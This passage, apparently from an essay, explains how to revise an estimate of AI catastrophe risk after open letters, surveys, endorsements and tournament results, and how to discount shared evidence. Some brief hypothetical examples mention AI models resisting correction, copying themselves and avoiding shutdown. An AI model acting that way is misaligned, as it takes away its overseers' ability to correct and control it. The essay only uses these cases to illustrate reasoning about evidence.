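The likelihood ratio is 32 to 30, or 1.07, which raises her estimate from 10% to 10.6%. She shouldn't use the new median divided by the old one, 1.2, as her likelihood ratio, because it compares two groups' answers and matches the ratio for a true shift only by coincidence.

If she later concluded from a breakdown by region that opinion really had shifted, her estimate would rise to 11.8%. If she concluded that nobody had changed their mind, she should end at 9.4%, slightly below where she started, because a shift was a little more likely if the risk is real.

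## Discounting for shared evidence

A researcher who reads an alarming paper might sign an open letter because of it, give a higher risk estimate in the next survey and later resign with a public warning. An assessor who raises her own estimate in response to the letter, the survey and the resignation has counted the paper three times, or four if she had already read it. Information that contributed to several signals, or to both a signal and her own estimate, is shared evidence, and she should count it only once.

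### Endorsements of an argument she has read

Suppose a respected computer scientist announces that he finds an argument for AI risk convincing. An outsider who hasn't read the argument learns that it is probably good, which is a reason to think the risk is more likely to be real. A specialist who has read it already has her own opinion of its quality, so she learns only that someone else agrees with her.

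Some invented numbers show how much this matters. The argument has a 60% chance of being sound if the risk is real and a 40% chance if it is not. The scientist endorses 80% of the sound arguments he reads and 40% of the unsound ones. For the outsider, the likelihood ratio of his endorsement is

(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.64 / 0.56

or 1.14. The specialist can tell sound arguments from unsound ones nine times in ten, and she has judged this one sound. Given her judgement, the chance that it really is sound is 93% if the risk is real and 86% if it is not. The scientist was therefore likely to endorse it in either case (77% against 74%), and for her the ratio is only 1.04. If both start at 10%, the outsider moves to 11.3% and the specialist to 10.4%.

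The specialist's small update is reasonable, because reading the argument had already multiplied her odds by 1.38, more than the endorsement is worth to the outsider. Even 1.04 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that she and the scientist make mistakes independently. If they trained in the same department, they could easily have overlooked the same flaw.

The endorsement is worth a little more, 1.07, to a specialist who had judged the argument unsound, because it suggests that she missed something. Specialists can also tell more easily whether a statement contains something new. Nicholas Joseph's comment on "Pacing the Frontier" describes how much of his team's research AI now does, and an outsider can't easily tell whether everyone in the field already knew that. If it is news to a specialist, she may have good reason to react more than the outsider does.

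### How far to defer to an equal

Philosophers have argued for two decades about what someone should do when a peer, meaning an equally well-informed and capable person, reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely.

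Adam Elga defends this view, known as the equal-weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that if a person thought beforehand that her friend was as likely as she was to be right in a disagreement of this kind, she should still think so once they disagree. Favouring her own answer would be absurd, he argues, because after many disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge simply from having sided with herself each time, without ever checking an answer.

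In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores what the original evidence supports. In an invented example, two assessors share evidence that supports a 10% risk, but both misread it, one arriving at 40% and the other at 60%. If they settle on 50%, they have followed the equal-weight view, but their estimate is still unreasonable. On Kelly's total-evidence view, people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. Someone who read the evidence correctly may therefore move less than someone who didn't.

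Kelly's view is hard to apply because the person who misread the evidence thinks she read it correctly. If we tell both friends at the restaurant that whoever did the sum correctly may keep her answer, both will keep their answers. Kelly can reply that people can misapply any rule, including the equal-weight view, and that this doesn't make the rule wrong. But a rule that depends on who was right is little help to an assessor deciding how to respond to a disagreement.

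For a long list of signatories, the choice between Kelly's view and the equal-weight view matters less than it seems to. Kelly accepts that enough peers who reached their opinions independently could outweigh anyone's own reading of the evidence, so the assessor has to find out how independent the signatories were. Elga thinks the equal-weight view requires people to revise their opinions much less in messy disputes than in arithmetic. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither may have considered the other a peer on the subject. Disputes about AI risk similarly involve disagreements about how soon powerful systems will arrive, how hard they will be to control and how well governments will respond. This exception is easy to abuse, since anyone can decide that their opponents are not their peers.

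*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical priors must hold the same probability if their current probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them. This is true even if they never exchange reasons. The same paper notes that people may not have identical priors, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. If people still disagree about AI after comparing their estimates, at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed.

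### What happened when forecasters exchanged reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants split roughly equally between superforecasters and experts on various risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other.

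*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and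 they overestimated how worried other people were.

Readers suggested simpler explanations. Scott Alexander suspected in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a second study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

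Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, on the advice of people including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

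| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median hardly moved in percentage points, but in odds it rose by a factor of 1.2, as much as the invented letter would move an assessor. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter. These changes made little difference because the gap between the groups was so large. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

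Much of this movement was caused by events outside the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the Center for AI Safety's statement, which came out the day before the project ended. The participant already knew the arguments, so the statement offered little new evidence that AI was dangerous, but it suggested that people might act. An outsider who had assumed that AI risk was science fiction could reasonably have raised their estimate because of the same statement.

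Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the remaining gap:

- **Misunderstanding.** They found moderate evidence against this. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the way that the other side would have. A few participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.
- **Different expectations for the next few years.** These explained little. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.
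- **Different expectations for the long term.** These explained more. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over a thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, their estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%.
- **Different views of the world.** The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

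The last two explanations roughly fit Aumann's theorem, because people who start from different assumptions can share all their evidence and still disagree. But the study can't rule out ordinary stubbornness. It was also a hard test, with only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed so strongly. Scientists in other fields don't change their minds easily in such projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

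The equal-weight view needs some reason to treat superforecasters and experts as peers, and their forecasting records provide one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That might justify giving the experts more weight on how fast AI will advance, but the questions covered three years at most and can't show which group is better at forecasting as far ahead as the end of the century.

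Even if she gives the groups equal weight, she still has to choose how to average their numbers. The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%.

### What a thousand signatures are worth

If people who have read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, a thousand of them are worth far fewer than a thousand independent judges. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how many independent judges such a group is equivalent to.

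Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity. Every estimate equals the truth plus an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

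If the experts were independent, the average of m of them would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 experts and a correlation r of 0.2, m is 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Adding more experts never raises m above 1 / r.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
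|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The result assumes that the experts are unbiased and equally accurate, that their errors follow a normal distribution, that every pair of experts has the same correlation, and that the assessor knows that correlation. Open letters don't meet these conditions. People choose whether to sign instead of giving an estimate, the list leaves out everyone who declined, and nobody has measured how strongly the signatories' errors correlate. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but even a small correlation means that the later names on a long list add almost no information.

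Without a discount for shared evidence, the calculation gives absurd results. Suppose one signature, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.05. A thousand independent signatures would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.05 to the power of 1,000, which is more than a billion trillion, and make catastrophe almost certain. Counting them as five independent signatures gives a ratio of 1.28, which raises a 10% estimate to 12.4%.

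The formula also shows why variety matters more than numbers. Ten signatories whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6 independent ones. If they came from two separate circles of five, with the same correlation within each circle and none between them, they would be worth 5.6. Agreement is worth even more between people whose errors tend to go in opposite directions. Two experts with a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones, which is why a joint statement from an AI company's lobbyist and a campaigner against the company would deserve attention.

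An assessor can discount for overlap with her own knowledge by counting herself as one of the experts. If her errors and those of 1,000 signatories all correlate at 0.2, the whole group is equivalent to about five independent judges. She is one of the five, so the letter adds about four. If she has read everything the signatories have and the correlation is 0.8, the group is equivalent to only about 1.25 judges, and the letter adds about a quarter as much as her own reading did.

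### Signing because others have signed

Signatories may also copy each other. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can ignore their own information and follow the crowd. Economists call this an information cascade. It differs from the availability cascade mentioned earlier, in which people believe a claim because they keep hearing it.

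Suppose people decide one after another whether to sign a warning. Each can see what everyone before them decided, and each has a private impression of the danger that has a 60% chance of being right. At first they consider danger and safety equally likely, and anyone who is exactly undecided follows their own impression. The first two people have the impression that AI is dangerous, and both sign. The third has the impression that AI is safe, but she can infer that the two people before her had the opposite one. Two impressions outweigh one, so she signs as well. The fourth person learns nothing from her signature, because she would have signed whatever her own impression was. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as she was, and they sign whatever their own impressions are.

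After 1,000 people have signed, the list still reflects only two people's impressions, which have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Cascades in this model reach the wrong answer 31% of the time, however many people join. If the same 1,000 people had decided privately, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

Real signatories don't see who declined, and many know a good deal about AI themselves, so open letters are unlikely to be pure cascades. But the model suggests that signatures collected before anyone could see the list are stronger evidence than those added below a column of famous names. Surveys have an advantage here because respondents answer alone, though they may have read the same letters beforehand.

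The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to take cascades seriously. For each group, one of the most informative questions about AI risk was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that people they trusted had seen surprising new information. That assumption is reasonable for the first person to change their mind, but it becomes less reasonable with each person who does so because others did.

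### Three letters and one breach

In practice, an assessor receives signals one at a time and has to decide how much each adds to those before it. Suppose three open letters appear in a year, and each would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 on its own. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73, and an estimate of 10% would rise to 16.1%.

But the letters share many signatories and rely on the same research, so she gives the second and third a quarter of the first one's weight each, in log-odds. Together, the three count as 1.5 letters, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2 to the power of 1.5, or about 1.31. The first letter raises her estimate from 10% to 11.8%. The second and third, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, raise it to 12.2% and then 12.7%. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives the same total weight for three sources with a correlation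 of 0.5.

Bayes' rule lets a forecaster multiply the likelihood ratios of any signals, even closely related ones, as long as each ratio takes the earlier signals as given. She then doesn't have to guess how much to discount each one. For a second open letter, she should estimate how likely it was to appear, given that the first had appeared, both if the risk is real and if it is not. If those probabilities are 63% and 60%, the ratio is 1.05.

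Asking the same question also keeps her from counting an incident twice. "Pacing the Frontier" came out days after the disclosure of the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach of this kind had a 60% chance of happening by then if the risk is real and a 50% chance if it is not. Suppose also that after a breach, employees have a 51% chance of publishing such a letter if the risk is real and a 50% chance if it is not. Without a breach, the chance of a letter is 20% whether or not the risk is real.

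For someone who hears about the letter but somehow missed the breach, the ratio is

(0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.386 / 0.35

or 1.10, and an estimate of 10% becomes 10.9%. Most of that comes from what the letter reveals about the breach. An assessor who had already counted the breach, with its ratio of 1.2, was at 11.8% when the letter appeared. For her its ratio is 51 to 50, or 1.02, and she should end at 12.0%. If she used 1.10 instead, she would end at 12.8% and would have counted most of the breach's effect on the letter a second time.

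The order in which she hears the news doesn't matter. If she learned of the letter first, she would go to 10.9%. The breach would then multiply her odds by only 1.11, because the letter had already raised her probability of a breach, and she would again end at 12.0%.

A letter with over a thousand names takes time to organise, so the breach may not have caused it, but the calculation only requires that a breach makes such a letter more likely or attracts more signatories. Comments still count separately if they reveal something the breach didn't.

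Incidents like this one come up repeatedly in resignation posts, company reports and polls, so it helps to note beside each signal which incidents influenced it. Dates can rule out some influences. The answers to AI Impacts' latest survey predate the breach, but the researchers whom Cybernews polled in October 2026 could have been reacting to it, so an assessor who had already counted the breach should give their answers less weight.

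### When weak-looking signals add up

People can also discount too much. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) presents a puzzle about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent, both among babies with the trait and among babies without it. How likely is a baby who tests positive on both to have the trait?

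Before any test, the odds are 1 to 99. A positive result on test A alone raises them to 70 to 30, so its likelihood ratio is 231. A positive result on test B alone raises them to 20 to 80, so its ratio is about 25. Together, the two results multiply the original odds by more than 5,700, which gives a probability of 98.3%.

Piccione and Rubinstein gave versions of the puzzle to students in New York and East Anglia, describing the trait only as very rare. In the version with 70% and 20%, 3% of 93 students answered correctly. Across three versions, about 60% used one of four simple rules, such as averaging the two percentages (which gives 45% in this version), taking the larger one (70%) or multiplying them (14%). Only about a fifth gave an answer above the larger percentage, although two independent positive results must be stronger evidence than either alone.

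Piccione and Rubinstein call the signals weak because each leaves room for doubt, but their likelihood ratios, 231 and 25, are far higher than is typical of open letters. Two independent letters, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise a 1% estimate only to 1.4%. The error matters most when several people have each found substantial evidence and report only their conclusions.

Two experts might both start at 1% and later both say 10%. If they read the same papers, an assessor who shares their starting point and trusts their reading should also say about 10%. If they found separate evidence, each has multiplied the odds by 11, and together their evidence justifies an estimate of 55%. Someone who averages their numbers would say 10% in both cases. So before combining two estimates, an assessor needs to know what evidence they are based on and where the experts started.

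Averaging can also stop a whole community from learning. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's models, each newcomer receives a private hint, asks one existing member for an opinion, and averages the two. If a third of the hints are wrong, then once opinions settle, a third of the community leans towards the wrong answer, and further newcomers don't change that share. If newcomers used Bayes' rule instead, the community could stay in a state where everyone knew the truth.

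Most public statements about AI rely on so much of the same evidence that they should be heavily discounted. The same discount would be wrong for results from two laboratories that separately tested different models, with different methods, and both found that the models resisted correction. Suppose each result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first raises the assessor's estimate from 10% to 25%, and the second raises it to 50%. If she cut the second to a quarter of its weight out of habit, as she did with the letters, her estimate would reach only about 30%.

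## Choosing how to revise the number, and by how much

Most people who hear about an open letter feel somewhat more worried and raise their estimate by an amount that seems about right, without ever writing down a likelihood ratio. Economists and psychologists have studied how such intuitive revisions go wrong, and their results can help an assessor choose a better method.

### Overreacting to weak evidence

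In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested how people's reactions to evidence depend on its strength. In their first experiment, 500 people played a card game online. A green deck held more spades than diamonds, and a purple deck held more diamonds than spades. The computer picked a deck at random, hid its colour and showed one card from it. Participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck, and accurate answers improved their chance of a larger bonus.

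The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward sizes that made the exact answer hard to work out mentally. For example, if the green deck had 202 spades and 135 diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse, drawing a spade would favour green by 202 to 135, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

Almost everyone moved their estimates in the right direction. When both decks had the same composition, so the card gave no information, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50%. But measured in log-odds, participants treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong cards as only about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a ratio of about 1.8. An earlier survey of such experiments had found mostly underreaction, but none of the single signals it covered had a ratio below 1.5.

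Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their guess toward the strength of a typical signal. In their model, a signal's strength is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign, and on average

perceived strength = k × (true strength)^b

The exponent b is the weight people put on their own reading of a signal's strength, with the rest of the weight going to the strength of a typical signal. It is close to 1 when signals vary a lot in strength and people read them accurately, and close to 0 when people can hardly tell signals apart and so react to all of them in much the same way. Together, k and b determine the signal strength at which overreaction turns into underreaction.

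The first experiment gave k = 0.88 and b = 0.76. The invented letter, with its ratio of 1.2, has a strength of 0.182. The perceived strength is 0.88 × 0.182^0.76, or 0.241, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.27. Someone who starts at 10% and reacts like the average card player would therefore go to 12.4% instead of 11.8%. The same formula gives these results for other signals:

| True ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct estimate, from 10% | Estimate by feel |
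|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 2.57 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 69.0% | 45.7% |

The error for any one letter is well under a percentage point. By far the largest error in the table is underreacting to a signal with a ratio of 20. But small errors in the same direction accumulate. Twelve independent letters with a ratio of 1.2 should take an assessor from 10% to about 50%, and if she reacted to each one like the average card player, she would end at 67%.

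The values of k and b differed in other versions of the experiment. When the probability of the green deck before the draw varied between a quarter and a half, k was 0.89 and b was 0.61, so people would perceive the letter's ratio as 1.37. In another version, only one deck had roughly equal numbers of both suits. This resembles a letter with a 60% chance of appearing if the risk is real and a 50% chance if it is not. In that version, k was 0.84 and b was 0.56, which gives a perceived ratio of 1.38 and an estimate of 13.3%.

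In another experiment, participants had no numbers from which to calculate the answer. Five hundred basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after a player made or missed a shot, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of a calculator built from real games. The fans gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight, and events in the last quarter less than two-thirds of it. With k = 0.40 and b = 0.41, they would have switched to underreacting at a ratio of only about 1.24 and perceived the letter's ratio as 1.22, which is almost correct. So what counts as a weak signal depends on the setting, and nobody has measured where people switch from overreacting to underreacting to news about AI.

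Markets show a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues analysed bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. They couldn't know the correct probabilities, so they measured movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Prices moved more than this early in a game or months before an option expired, and generally moved less close to the end. For options, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry. This test uses the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and market prices also reflect things other than beliefs.

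If the pattern extends to much longer periods, people are more likely to overreact than underreact to a letter about a catastrophe that might happen decades from now. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) also describes more overreaction in economic forecasts at longer horizons. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) finds that people overreact when the setting is complex, the signals are noisy or the news is surprising, all of which are common in AI.

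But people can also overreact to strong signals. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) point out that a signal's strength can depend on several features, and that neglecting one of them can make people too sensitive to another. For example, someone who notices that a letter has a thousand signatories but doesn't ask how many of them rely on the same evidence might overreact to the letter, whether it is weak or strong evidence.

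People may also underreact to weak signals because they ignore them or are unsure which way they point. Readers might underreact to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI company employees, because its mild wording could seem either alarming or reassuring. Reactions also vary from person to person. In a laboratory experiment, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024, *Belief Bias Identification*) found large individual differences, with optimism and pessimism among the main causes.

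An assessor therefore can't correct her intuition with a formula. If she intuitively judges the letter's ratio to be 1.27, the values of k and b from different experiments imply true ratios from 1.11 to 1.33, so she would do better to calculate the change.

### What accurate forecasters do

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied how forecasters revised their probabilities in a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample had 515 people and 481 questions, such as whether a particular leader would lose power by a given date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question was twice the squared difference between 100% and the probability a forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect score is zero, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

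The researchers divided forecasters by how often and by how much they changed their numbers, then scored them on a separate set of questions:

| Typical pattern | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

People who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their results don't show that making smaller changes would make anyone more accurate. People who made frequent updates started out no more accurate than others but improved over time.

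Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated every forecaster's record as if all their revisions had been larger or smaller. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average score of the final forecasts by 0.3%, and making them smaller would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. A test based on movement suggested instead that forecasts moved too much on average, so the evidence that forecasters underreacted is weak.

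An hour of training improved people's accuracy by about 8% to 10% and made their revisions about 12% smaller. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen and to combine several sources, but it included no general advice to make small revisions.

This need not conflict with the card game, where people overreacted to weak evidence. The average change in the tournament was 20 percentage points, and going from 40% to 60% implies a ratio of 2.25, a signal strength at which the card players also underreacted. The median change was 19 points, so even the "small" changes were typically much larger than the 1.8 points the letter warrants, and the tournament can't show whether changes that small help.

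The time scale was also much shorter. Half the questions lasted 81 days or less, so forecasters could soon see how they had done, but nobody will learn for decades whether a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2070 was a good estimate. An assessor can still learn from the tournament that she'll probably gain more from improving her initial 10% than from deciding whether a letter should add one point or two.

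### Calculating each signal separately

The most direct method is the one used so far, which divides the assessor's 60% by her 50% to give the letter a ratio of 1.2. This works well for a distinct signal that she could have described in advance, but much less well for a month of gloomy news coverage, because it is hard to say what the alternative would have been.

The result is sensitive to the gap between her two probabilities. If the 60% should have been 55%, the ratio is 1.1 and her new estimate is 10.9%. If it should have been 65%, the ratio is 1.3 and the estimate is 12.6%. But if both probabilities are five points too low, the ratio is 65 to 55, or 1.18, and the estimate is 11.6%, close to her original result. She should therefore spend most of her time on how much the risk would change the probability of the letter, and less on how common such letters are.

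The method fails if she works backward from the answer she wants. If she feels that a letter deserves a two-point rise, she can easily pick a pair of probabilities that produces one. It helps to write the probabilities down before the letter appears, and to ask someone who thinks the risk is low how likely the letter would be in a safe world.

Calculation also removes only part of the error that Augenblick and colleagues found. Their card players had all the numbers they needed, so a calculator would have corrected their answers. The basketball fans didn't have all the numbers, and an assessor is in much the same position. If she guesses the two probabilities, she may exaggerate the gap between them.

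### Keeping a running ledger

If signals arrive regularly, she can keep a ledger in log-odds, with one line for each signal. This example uses Turing's decibans, and all its ratios are invented:

| Entry | Ratio | Decibans | Running total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | −9.54 | 10.0% |
| Open letter | 1.2 | +0.79 | −8.75 | 11.8% |
| Second letter, from many of the same people | 1.05 | +0.21 | −8.54 | 12.3% |
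| Three months without a serious incident | 0.9 | −0.46 | −9.00 | 11.2% |
| Correction to the first letter, now 1.1 | 0.92 | −0.38 | −9.37 | 10.4% |

The last line shows the ledger's main advantage, which is that it makes past judgements easier to correct. If she discovers that much of the first letter repeated a report she had already counted, and decides that the letter's ratio should have been 1.1, she can enter the difference without remembering what she thought when the letter came out. This correction would be much harder if she had stored only the latest percentage. A ledger also lets another person see which judgements they disagree with.

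Keeping the ledger takes some discipline, because each ratio has to allow for the entries above it, and quiet months need entries too. Small exaggerations also compound in a long ledger. If a forecaster overstates forty ratios by just 3% each, always toward higher risk, her estimate will be 27% when it should be 10%. No single entry would look wrong, so she needs to compare the total occasionally with an estimate made another way.

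### Revising one part of a model

Some assessors estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving by the date her estimate covers, a 25% chance of escaping human control if it arrives, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it escapes. Her estimate of the risk is then 10%.

She can now apply each signal to the stage it is about. If the letter is 1.2 times as likely when AI will escape control as when it won't, and has no bearing on the other stages, the 25% becomes 28.6%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.286 × 0.5, or 11.4%. This is less than 11.8% because the letter is also evidence for futures in which AI escapes but no catastrophe follows. The ratio applies to the odds, so if she multiplied the 25% by 1.2 directly, as people often do, she would wrongly get 30% and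 an overall risk of 12%.

This method works best for signals with a narrow subject. Most of what was new in Paul Christiano's statement of September 2026 was about timing, so it belongs in the first stage. If it persuaded her to raise the 80% to 85%, her overall estimate would rise to 10.6%.

She has to maintain more numbers, though, and they are connected. If AI arrives sooner, there may be less time to make it safe, so changing her estimate for the first stage can require changing the second. A general warning may be relevant to all three stages, so she could easily count it more than once. If she applied the letter's ratio of 1.2 to each stage, she would get 12.9%.

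The model can also leave things out. This one covers only AI that escapes control, so a signal about people misusing AI wouldn't change any of its stages, and she might wrongly conclude that the signal doesn't matter. A long chain can also mislead her, because multiplying the probabilities of many plausible-looking stages tends to give a small number, particularly if she forgets that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

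### Saving signals for a scheduled review

An assessor can also change her estimate only on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter, and consider all the new signals together. After the letter, her published estimate stays at 10% until the next review. This suits a steady flow of weak, overlapping signals, because shared signatories and repeated incidents are much easier to spot when the signals are side by side. She also avoids revising her estimate when a story is getting the most attention.

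Infrequent updating went with poor scores in the tournament, where half the questions opened and closed within 81 days, roughly one quarter. For a question that lasts fifty years, quarterly reviews are frequent relative to its length, since they allow two hundred revisions.

The drawback is that her number is sometimes out of date, which matters if she has to act before the next review. She can set an exception in advance, such as reconsidering immediately if any signal seems to have a ratio above 1.5.

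Judging all the letters together by feel would be a mistake. Suppose the twelve independent letters all arrive in one quarter. Their combined ratio is about 8.9, but the formula from the card game predicts that she would treat it as 4.9 and raise her estimate to 35%. The correct estimate is still 50%, and reacting to each letter as it arrived would have taken her to 67%. Her estimate could fall even further below 50%, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength. She should therefore still multiply the ratios, after discounting for overlap.

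Some people use a review to estimate the risk again from scratch, which can catch errors that a ledger would carry forward but also adds noise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, superforecasters answered the same questions twice, two months apart, and their second answers for 2030 barely agreed with their first. If the assessor might say 8% one day and 12% on another, a fresh estimate can easily differ from the old one by more than any letter should change it. She can make the new estimate without looking at the old one, then compare it with her ledger and look for a reason if the two disagree.

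Reviews that never change the number are somewhat suspect too. In the tournament, forecasters who often re-entered their previous forecast were slightly less accurate than others, though more was happening on the questions they forecast.

### Keeping a range

A range shows readers how unsure the assessor is. Suppose she thinks reasonable methods give anything from 5% to 20%. If she is confident the letter's ratio is 1.2, she applies it to both ends and gets about 6% to 23%. A published range also discourages readers from treating 10% and 12% as a disagreement.

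A forecaster who gives a range should state what it means. It could cover the results of different models, the opinions of different experts, or the numbers she would have given on different days. The event will either happen or not, so a range from 5% to 20% can't describe the outcome itself.

Her range becomes too wide to be useful if every ratio is also a range. Suppose the letter's ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1.4. If she applies the low value to the bottom of her range and the high value to the top, she gets 5% to 26%. After ten independent letters like this, her range would be 5% to 88%, and she would have learned almost nothing. This method assumes that her errors could all be as large as possible and in the same direction. She can instead use her best single ratio for each signal and review the width of the range separately.

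A range may also be so wide, such as "between 1% and 50%", that almost no news would change it and nobody could score it as a forecast. And if a decision depends on whether the risk is above 12%, a range of 6% to 23% doesn't settle it. The person deciding will have to give more weight to some parts of the range than to others, which comes close to choosing a single number.

### Asking a language model

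An assessor might hope to let AI decide how to revise the number, and by how much. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tested how six models changed their forecasts after reading a news item. It paired 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news updates, and compared each model's change with that of the site's human forecasters over the same period.

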